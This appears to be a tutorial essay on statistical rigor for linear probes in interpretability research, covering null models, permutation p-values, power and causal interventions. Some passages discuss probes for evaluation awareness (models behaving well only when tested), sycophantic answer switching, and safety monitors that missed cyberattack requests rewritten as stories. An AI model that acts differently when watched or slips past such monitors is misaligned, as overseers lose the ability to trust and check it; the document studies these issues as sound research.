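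The safest comparison, which Kaplan proposed for proxies, is to add the activations to the baseline and measure how much the held-out error falls. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives. Braun simulated activations that carried no trace of training on the benchmark and tested the largest difference across layers. It was falsely significant in 3 percent of runs when the baseline had 96 inputs and in 99 percent when it had 1,200. The larger baseline had more weights to estimate from the same data, so its accuracy fell from 65 to 57 percent and the probe's lead grew.

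Ordinary shuffling cannot correct this, because it breaks the labels' link to the surface features as well as their link to the activations. To test whether the activations add information beyond the surface features, the researcher can shuffle labels only among texts with similar features, such as those of the same length and format.

### Randomising the target or the predictors

McShane and Wyner kept the real temperatures and replaced the proxies with random series. A probe researcher can likewise replace the activations with random series, or keep the activations and generate random targets. Random targets are usually better for testing whether the activations and target are related. The researcher then has to imitate only one series instead of thousands of interdependent activations, and avoids the interpolation that Kaplan found with large sets of smooth random predictors.

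The random targets have to copy everything that makes the real target easy to match by chance. This may include its autocorrelation, differences between documents, a tendency to rise towards the end, or its share of positive labels. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) uses probes to locate pockets in proteins and shuffles the pocket labels only within each protein. Shuffling them across proteins would also change the size of each protein's pocket, which would make the null model too easy to beat.

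Replacing the predictors, for example with the activations of a random-weight network, is the right choice when the claim is about what training added.

The researcher also has to decide which parts of the analysis will use the random target. Geirnaert and colleagues substituted other speech only at the scoring stage. They describe a study that instead trained models on mismatched data and tested them on matched data. They avoided this design because the test data still contain the real relationship, so the comparison measures how much the training helped. For a weak probe, both the fitting and the scoring should use the random target, because the fit varies from one draw to the next. In Braun's simulations, keeping the fitted probe and resampling only the texts gave false positives in up to 9 percent of runs, while refitting the probe to shuffled labels kept the rate between 2 and 2.5 percent.

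Refitting the probe to random labels can be fast, because the table that multiplies the training targets in the ridge formula derived earlier depends only on the activations and the penalty. The researcher can calculate the table once and multiply it by each new set of labels. With 1,000 texts in each of two groups and 2,048 activations per text, Braun needed 6.5 seconds to build the table and 2.4 seconds for 2,000 draws. Refitting from scratch each time would have taken about 1.9 hours. A researcher who chooses the penalty λ from the data needs one table for each candidate value. This shortcut doesn't work for random predictors, because every draw changes the table.

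### Correcting for the search over layers

A researcher who tries a probe on 32 layers and reports the best one has had 32 chances to succeed by accident. If the layers were independent, at least one would pass a 5 percent threshold by chance in 81 percent of analyses (1 − 0.95³²). Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower by an amount that depends on how similar they are.

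The solution is to search the layers in every random draw too, and to compare the best real score with the best score from each draw. Here is an invented example with three layers and two draws:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Random draw 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Random draw 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

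At layer 20, neither random draw comes near the real score. But if draw 1 had been the real data, the researcher would have reported layer 30 and a score of 0.11, so draw 1 counts as a null score above the real one.

Each draw should use the same random labels at every layer, as in *One Mistake, Three Layers* and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). This preserves the similarity between layers. Shuffling the labels separately for each layer would make the layers' chance scores independent, so the best chance score would usually be too high and the test would lose power.

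The same approach works for more complicated rules. *One Mistake, Three Layers* looks for the first layer at which the probe's score exceeds a threshold and stays above it for five consecutive stages. To measure how often this happens by chance, it applies the rule to each shuffled run in turn, with thresholds calculated from the other shuffled runs. If researchers instead choose the layer using only training data, they should redo the selection for each draw and then score the chosen layer on held-out data.

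Statisticians have used the maximum in this way since at least 1993. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applied it to claims that different networks develop similar representations. Such studies often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which means 1,024 comparisons for two 32-layer networks. Correcting for this search and for the number of activations per layer removed most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall similarity, but networks still agreed on which examples are close neighbours.

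Researchers rarely search over layers alone. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 configurations of a deception probe and found that the system prompt explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer. The best of 2,000 independent useless probes would on average score about 3.4 standard deviations above chance, compared with 2.1 for the best of 32. Someone who reports the best configuration therefore has to repeat the search over prompts, training sets and layers in every draw, or score that configuration on fresh data.

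### The p-value and the number of draws

For B random draws, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real result, which is another draw under the null hypothesis. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact for valid permutations if the drawn arrangements differ from one another and from the real one. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that much published software leaves out the 1. Omitting it makes p-values too small by about 1/B and can make them zero.

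Since the numerator is at least 1, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 draws, 0.005 for 199 and 0.001 for 999. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) made 200 draws for each of five representations and got a p-value of 1/201, or 0.00498, for each. The real score was above all 200 null scores in every case, but the p-values cannot show which representation is most strongly related to the target.

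*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any number of draws, B, and that B determines only its resolution and power. Using the maximum over layers reduces the number of draws needed. If a researcher tested 480 probes separately and divided the 5 percent threshold by 480, no result could be significant with fewer than 9,599 draws. Comparing the best score with the best score from each draw is a single test, so 19 draws are enough in principle, although a few hundred give a much steadier p-value.

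Neither more draws nor duplicate examples can make up for too few independent examples. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps high and low labels within matched pairs and records a result as "not testable" if there are fewer than eight distinct pairs. Eight pairs allow 2⁸ = 256 arrangements. Four pairs allow only 16, which makes the smallest possible one-sided p-value about 0.06.

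### Planting a known signal

A non-significant result means little unless the test could have found a signal. Smerdon tested this for temperature with real thermometer records. For a probe, the researcher can plant a signal by constructing an artificial target

y* = √w × s + √(1 − w) × u

where s is a random weighted combination of the real activations, u is a smooth random target, both have a variance of 1, and w is the share of the target's variance that comes from the activations. A probe will recover less than w on held-out data because it has to estimate the weights. The researcher therefore adjusts w until the average held-out R² equals the strength of interest, then runs the complete test on a few hundred such targets. The share of significant results is the power.

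The artificial signal should resemble the suspected one. If a real signal is likely to be spread over many activations, the artificial one should be too, because a method that finds a concentrated signal can miss a diffuse one. The planted target also has to be about as smooth as the real one.

The planted signals should vary in strength, because power at exactly the observed strength follows almost entirely from the p-value and so adds little. Braun recommends reporting a detection floor, the weakest effect that the test detects with 80 percent power. With w set to zero, the planted targets contain no signal, and about 5 percent of them should pass a 5 percent threshold. A much higher share would point to a mistake in the analysis.

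### An invented example with an undecided result

The data in this example are invented. A researcher has 40 conversations of 30 turns each, with a rating of the user's frustration at every turn. The claim is that a language model's activations are related to these ratings. Frustration changes slowly, and some users are frustrated throughout.

The researcher fits ridge probes to all 32 layers, holding out whole conversations. The best layer has an R² of 0.06. A baseline that uses message length, punctuation and position predicts nothing. The researcher then repeats the full analysis, including the search over layers, on 199 draws from each of two null models. One shuffles the ratings across all 1,200 turns. The other generates random ratings that match the real ones in smoothness within conversations and in variation between conversations.

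| Null model | 95th percentile of R² | Draws at or above 0.06 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ratings | 0.01 | 0 of 199 | 0.005 |
| Smoothness-matched random ratings | 0.07 | 23 of 199 | (1 + 23)/200 = 0.12 |

The 1,200 turns are not independent, so the second null model is the relevant one. Under that model, random ratings reach a score of 0.06 about one time in eight, so the result is not significant. The same score looks remarkable against the shuffled ratings because shuffling treats the turns as independent.

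The researcher then plants signals that give an average R² of 0.06, and the test detects them in 35 percent of runs and misses them in 65 percent. Without any signal, the test gives a non-significant result 95 percent of the time. The non-significant result the researcher observed is therefore only 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5, times as likely without a signal as with one of this strength. Someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely would now give "no signal" a probability of 59 percent, so the proper verdict is "undecided". If the test had detected 95 percent of the planted signals, the ratio would be 19, and "no signal of this strength" would be a reasonable conclusion.

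The researcher needs more conversations, not more random draws. With 199 draws, the p-value has a standard error of about 0.02, so 10,000 draws would probably give a p-value between 0.07 and 0.17. In a normal approximation, 35 percent power means that the signal is on average 1.26 standard errors above zero, and 80 percent power requires 2.49. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so reaching 80 percent power would take about four times as many conversations, (2.49/1.26)², or 160 in total. Eighty conversations would give about 55 percent power. Lengthening the existing conversations would help much less, because turns from one conversation add little independent information.

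If the result were still not significant with 160 conversations and 80 percent power, the ratio would be 0.95/0.20, or nearly 5, which is moderate evidence against a signal of this strength.

A better probe could also increase the test's power. Averaging several raters' judgements would reduce noise in the target, and combining layers might help if each contains part of the signal. The researcher could also have actors play frustrated users in a randomly chosen half of the conversations, which would make an ordinary shuffle of the conversation labels valid. But an improved probe needs to be tested on new conversations, because trying ten versions on the same 40 and keeping the best would be another search.

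When researchers estimate a baseline from data, the p-value has to reflect the error in that estimate. Braun examined how a probe's accuracy changed from layer to layer in real models, and subtracted the pattern expected from surface differences alone. Braun estimated that pattern by splitting texts from outside the training data into two dissimilar groups. One result had a p-value of 0.0075. But the estimated pattern depended on how the texts were split, and repeating the split showed that this uncertainty was 1.30 to 1.56 times as large as the spread of the null scores. Including it made the null distribution 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide and raised the p-value to 0.0745, so Braun issued no verdict.

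### A published probe for awareness of being tested

A model that recognises safety tests could behave well only during them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of the difference between testing and deployment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built six training sets and, for each set, made a probe at each of the model's 80 layers by taking the difference between the average activations for test-related and deployment-related text, which gave 480 probes. For each training set, they kept the probe with the highest AUROC on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains both test prompts and ordinary requests.

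The main analysis used a probe from layer 23. It was trained on 203 questions about whether the model was being evaluated, each with a yes and a no answer. Its AUROC on the SAD prompts was 0.816.

| Step | What Nguyen and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model internally represents the difference between tests and real use |
| Score | AUROC on SAD prompts, then accuracy on other datasets |
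| Split | Separate training questions, but the same SAD prompts for choosing the layer and scoring the probe |
| Baseline | Prompt length (AUROC 0.584) and number of special characters (0.598) |
| Null models | Random directions at the same layer (0.517) |
| Full analysis on random draws | None |
| p-value | Below 0.0001, with no description of the test |
| Positive control | None |
| Results for every null model | Yes, for the one they used |

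The missing correction for the search probably makes little difference here. The SAD validation set has 400 prompts. If half are tests, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the best of 480 independent useless probes would score about 0.59 on average, far below 0.816. The lack of a positive control is also a minor problem, since a positive control mainly helps interpret a failure to find a signal. The unexplained p-value is harder to assess. If it came from a permutation test, the test would have needed at least 10,000 draws.

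The baselines are the weakest part because length and special characters, each used alone, capture only a fraction of what distinguishes a benchmark question from a casual request. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it misclassified some users' maths questions as tests.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this problem by training probes on a smaller Llama model to distinguish benchmark questions from the opening messages of real chatbot conversations, after matching the two groups for length. Another language model then rewrote the real messages in a benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe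 was responding to the layout.

Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose (test or real use) and format (benchmark or casual). It misclassified only 7.2 percent of the rewritten messages and recognised all the casual test prompts. This suggests the activations contain information about more than format. However, the casual test prompts all came from one dataset of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

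Her results show that the scores of Nguyen and colleagues' probe on benchmark questions and user requests could depend heavily on format, and that the most important missing comparison was a baseline using layout and word patterns. They do not refute the probe, which came from yes-or-no questions and a larger model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls better for format when building its probe, using 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. It then scores the probe on four separate datasets, but these include school maths problems and real chatbot conversations, so differences in format could still affect the scores.

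## What a signal that beats the null model has shown

Suppose the researcher studying frustration collects 160 conversations and the result becomes significant. The activations then predict the ratings better than they predict comparable random ratings. This does not show that training put the information there, that the network uses it, or that the probe will work on new kinds of input. Each of those claims needs different evidence.

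| Claim | Null model or experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| The target is predictable from the activations | Random targets as smooth as the real one |
| Training made it predictable | Networks with random weights |
| The network uses the information | Removing or changing it, compared with equally large random changes |
| The probe will work on new kinds of input | Labelled examples of those inputs |

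### Information that plays no part in the output

Later layers respond only to some combinations of a layer's activations. In the simplest case, the next step computes w·h, the sum of the activations h weighted by w. Moving h by c along a direction d changes this sum by c(w·d). If d is at right angles to w, the sum doesn't change, however accurately a probe can predict a property from d.

Networks often retain information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. A probe then predicted the tense of new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate after past-tense training and 82.9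 percent after mixed training, while guessing would give 50 percent.

Much of this information came from the networks' word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial embeddings, the two accuracies fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent. So even when the information came from training, it may have been training for a different task.

In an experiment with artificial data, Ravichander and colleagues used networks that classified whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep details the task doesn't require.

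### Removing a property from the activations

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the output worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT in four steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations.
2. Remove the direction d it relies on, by replacing h with h − (h·d)d, where d has length 1. With more than two labels, there are several such directions.
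3. Fit a new classifier to what remains and repeat, until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure how well it predicts words.

A large change can damage a network no matter what it removes, so the null model removes the same number of random directions. As a second control, the researchers gave the true labels back to the network and retrained the part of it that comes after the removal. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the drop in accuracy.

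BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94 percent before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
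| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, yet removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. The result also depended on the task. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for removing random directions. A finding that a network does not use some information therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

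The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both grammatical relations and the 45 parts of speech, so the original method could not show that BERT uses either.

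They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE removes all the information about a property that a linear classifier could use. Removing grammatical relations lowered word accuracy to 79.5 percent with mean projection and 86.8 percent with LEACE, while random removal left it near 94 percent. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations became stronger, but the estimated effect shrank from 87 percentage points to between 7 and 15.

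### Why interventions can mislead

*Refit the Probe* shows that removing only the single direction a probe found, as many researchers do, usually leaves the information in place. In one of its state-tracking networks, a probe was 98.7 percent accurate before its direction was removed, and a new probe was 98.8 percent accurate afterwards.

Suppose a layer stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). A network that relies on the second copy will work as before, even though it depends entirely on the property. In one pretrained network, removing the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by 0.02 percent, but removing every direction that a linear probe could use eliminated almost all of it. Refitting the probe after the removal is an easy way to check for remaining copies, although a linear probe cannot detect information stored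 nonlinearly.

A direction can also beat its null model without detectably affecting behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give a correct answer and then switch to a wrong one when the user objects. They computed each model's direction as the average difference between its activations before switching and before refusing to switch on the same question. They required the direction to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions and to score well above the results from labels shuffled within each question.

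| Model | Did the direction pass? | Change in the rate of switching after removal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Yes, AUROC 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Yes, AUROC 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | No | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Aamir and Bin Adil concluded that a probe's quality, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction matters. Three models are too few to establish this. The interval for the smallest model includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction could matter as much as the one in the larger Qwen model. They also removed only one direction, so the Llama model could have relied on another copy of the information.

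Removing one direction sometimes eliminates most of an effect. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examined how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. Removing a single direction left at most 15 percent of this influence in 19 models, while removing a random direction left at least 75 percent.

More often the probe and the network share only some of the features they rely on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, by their importance to a truth probe and by their importance to the model's own output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's true-or-false answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. The rate was 6 percent for features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random features.

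Another common test is steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations. Steering can fail even when detection is almost perfect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found two directions that each separated fake from real items with an AUROC near 1. They had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, and of 0.12 and −0.06 with the direction that changed the model's behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that should make answers more accurate. In small tests, all seven changed the outputs, but none consistently improved them.

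An intervention may produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Large changes can push activations outside their usual range and switch on what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, which are inactive on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. A typical intervention changed the activations for "The king from Paris said that" to make the model continue with "she" instead of "he".

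Common distance measures, which check how unusual the altered activations are, were worse than guessing at identifying which successful interventions had used a planted pathway. A better test forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. When only the combination of activations was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

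In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30 percent did for one kind of intervention, which searches for an effective direction after researchers exclude the most obvious ones. Ordinary interventions therefore seem fairly safe from the detectable form of this problem, but results from such a search need more caution.

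### Twenty-seven histories of the past thousand years

For climate proxies, the new inputs are proxy values from the centuries before thermometers. McShane and Wyner compared 27 methods on the 93 proxies that go back more than 1,000 years. The methods had similar errors on held-out temperatures but produced very different temperature histories. Some used between one and 20 principal components of the proxies. Others selected predictors with the Lasso or by stepwise regression, which adds or drops them one at a time. The rest first predicted patterns in local temperatures, then used these to estimate the hemispheric average.

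The model with one principal component produced a hockey stick. The estimates rose steadily going back in time with ten components, so recent warmth looked unexceptional. A model using five components of the proxies and five of local temperatures showed a warm medieval period followed by a cold period.

Suppose two proxies both track temperature perfectly from 1850 to 1998. A model that uses only the first, one that uses only the second and one that averages them will all have the same held-out error. But if the first proxy indicates +0.5 °C for the year 1200 and the second −0.3 °C, the three models will estimate +0.5, −0.3 and +0.1 °C for that year. Comparing the models with random series would not help choose between them, because that comparison also uses only the years from 1850 to 1998.

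The real models also performed similarly because they all predicted weakly, and even a constant had comparable errors. The 27 curves had no error bars, but when McShane and Wyner calculated the full uncertainty for their own reconstruction, the range was wide enough to contain all the other published reconstructions they considered. The 27 curves are therefore better evidence of uncertainty about the past than of real disagreement about it.

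### Probes that score alike and then diverge

Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests are a close parallel. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of code. The four probes below differ mainly in how they combine each token's score. On ordinary short prompts, all four gave false alarms about 1 percent of the time or less.

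| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest scores on 20 learned scales | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

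Scores on short prompts alone would have given little reason to prefer the third probe to the second or fourth. Averaging fails on long prompts because a 100-token request makes up only about 0.01 percent of the text. Taking the highest score makes harmless text more likely to cross the threshold just because it is long. The largest of 1,000 independent random scores is typically 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the largest of 900,000 is typically 4.8.

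The developers could discover this by constructing long prompts, which they could also use for training. Adding them to the training data reduced a weighted-average probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.3 percent, but made training 22 times as expensive.

Probes of the same design can diverge too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on different subsets of the same data, and their weights had an average cosine of only 0.25. Such probes may still agree on familiar texts. If Σ is the covariance table of the activations, the scores from weights w₁ and w₂ have a correlation of

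w₁′Σw₂ / √[(w₁′Σw₁)(w₂′Σw₂)]

Suppose two activations have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98, and two probes each use a different one. The probes' weights are at right angles, but their scores also have a correlation of 0.98. If the correlation between the activations falls to 0.1 on new texts, the correlation between the scores does too, and the probes cannot both remain highly accurate. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses a measure like this correlation between scores to predict how well a probe will do on new data. The measure compares the probe with the direction that best separates the new classes, so it still requires information about those classes.

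A probe can score lower on new data even when the network still has the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether an answer is correct became much weaker on unfamiliar tasks, but probes trained on those tasks still did well, so the activations still contained the information in a different form. The score may also fall because the inputs contain less of the information. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on shifted data, and the raw score could not distinguish a worse representation in the network from a quantity that had become harder to infer from the inputs.

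Some probes still work when conditions differ from those they were trained on. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had mixed up facts given in its prompt, then tested them without retraining after changing the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material. Under each change, the probes remained better than the model's own confidence at detecting mix-ups on all six models. With two of these changes at once, they remained better on five of the six.

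### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that researchers often lump together.

| Problem | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected search | The best of 32 layers looks good by chance |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A linear probe for a property stored in nonlinear form |
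| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The 27 temperature histories |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not the one the claim is about | Treating predictable information as information the network uses |

Null models mainly address estimation error, if researchers repeat the full analysis on each random draw. The paper argues that they also address much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. They do for claims about what a network has learned, because random-weight networks can show how much is predictable without learning, but claims about what a network uses require an intervention. Misspecification shows up as a large remaining error, whatever the null model.

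Non-identifiability is the hardest of the four because more data of the same kind will not remove it. The paper illustrates this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit changes nothing because the other is enough. One researcher could conclude that the network works through A and another that it works through B, and both explanations would predict every output. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation based on B alone does not predict. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 likewise rules out the explanation based on A alone. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and the paper recommends reporting all that remain.

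### Prediction without a claim about mechanism

Many uses of probes require no claim about how the network works. Kramár and colleagues compared probes by error rate and cost, neither of which depends on whether Gemini uses the information they detect. Their best probes had error rates comparable to those of a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Ravichander and colleagues warned against using probes to explain a network's decisions, but accepted that probes can show what information is available for later use, however it got there.

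This is a good defence of probes as monitors, but null models are still necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false discoveries if it lacks a null model or a measure of uncertainty. Even a highly accurate monitor is not worth building if it does no better than a count of suspicious words.

Knowing the mechanism can also help researchers judge where a prediction will hold, as it does for tree rings from 1400. Monitor developers can more often test new conditions directly, but attackers will look for inputs that nobody has tested. When another language model rewrote cyberattack requests as stories, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of ordinary short attacks.
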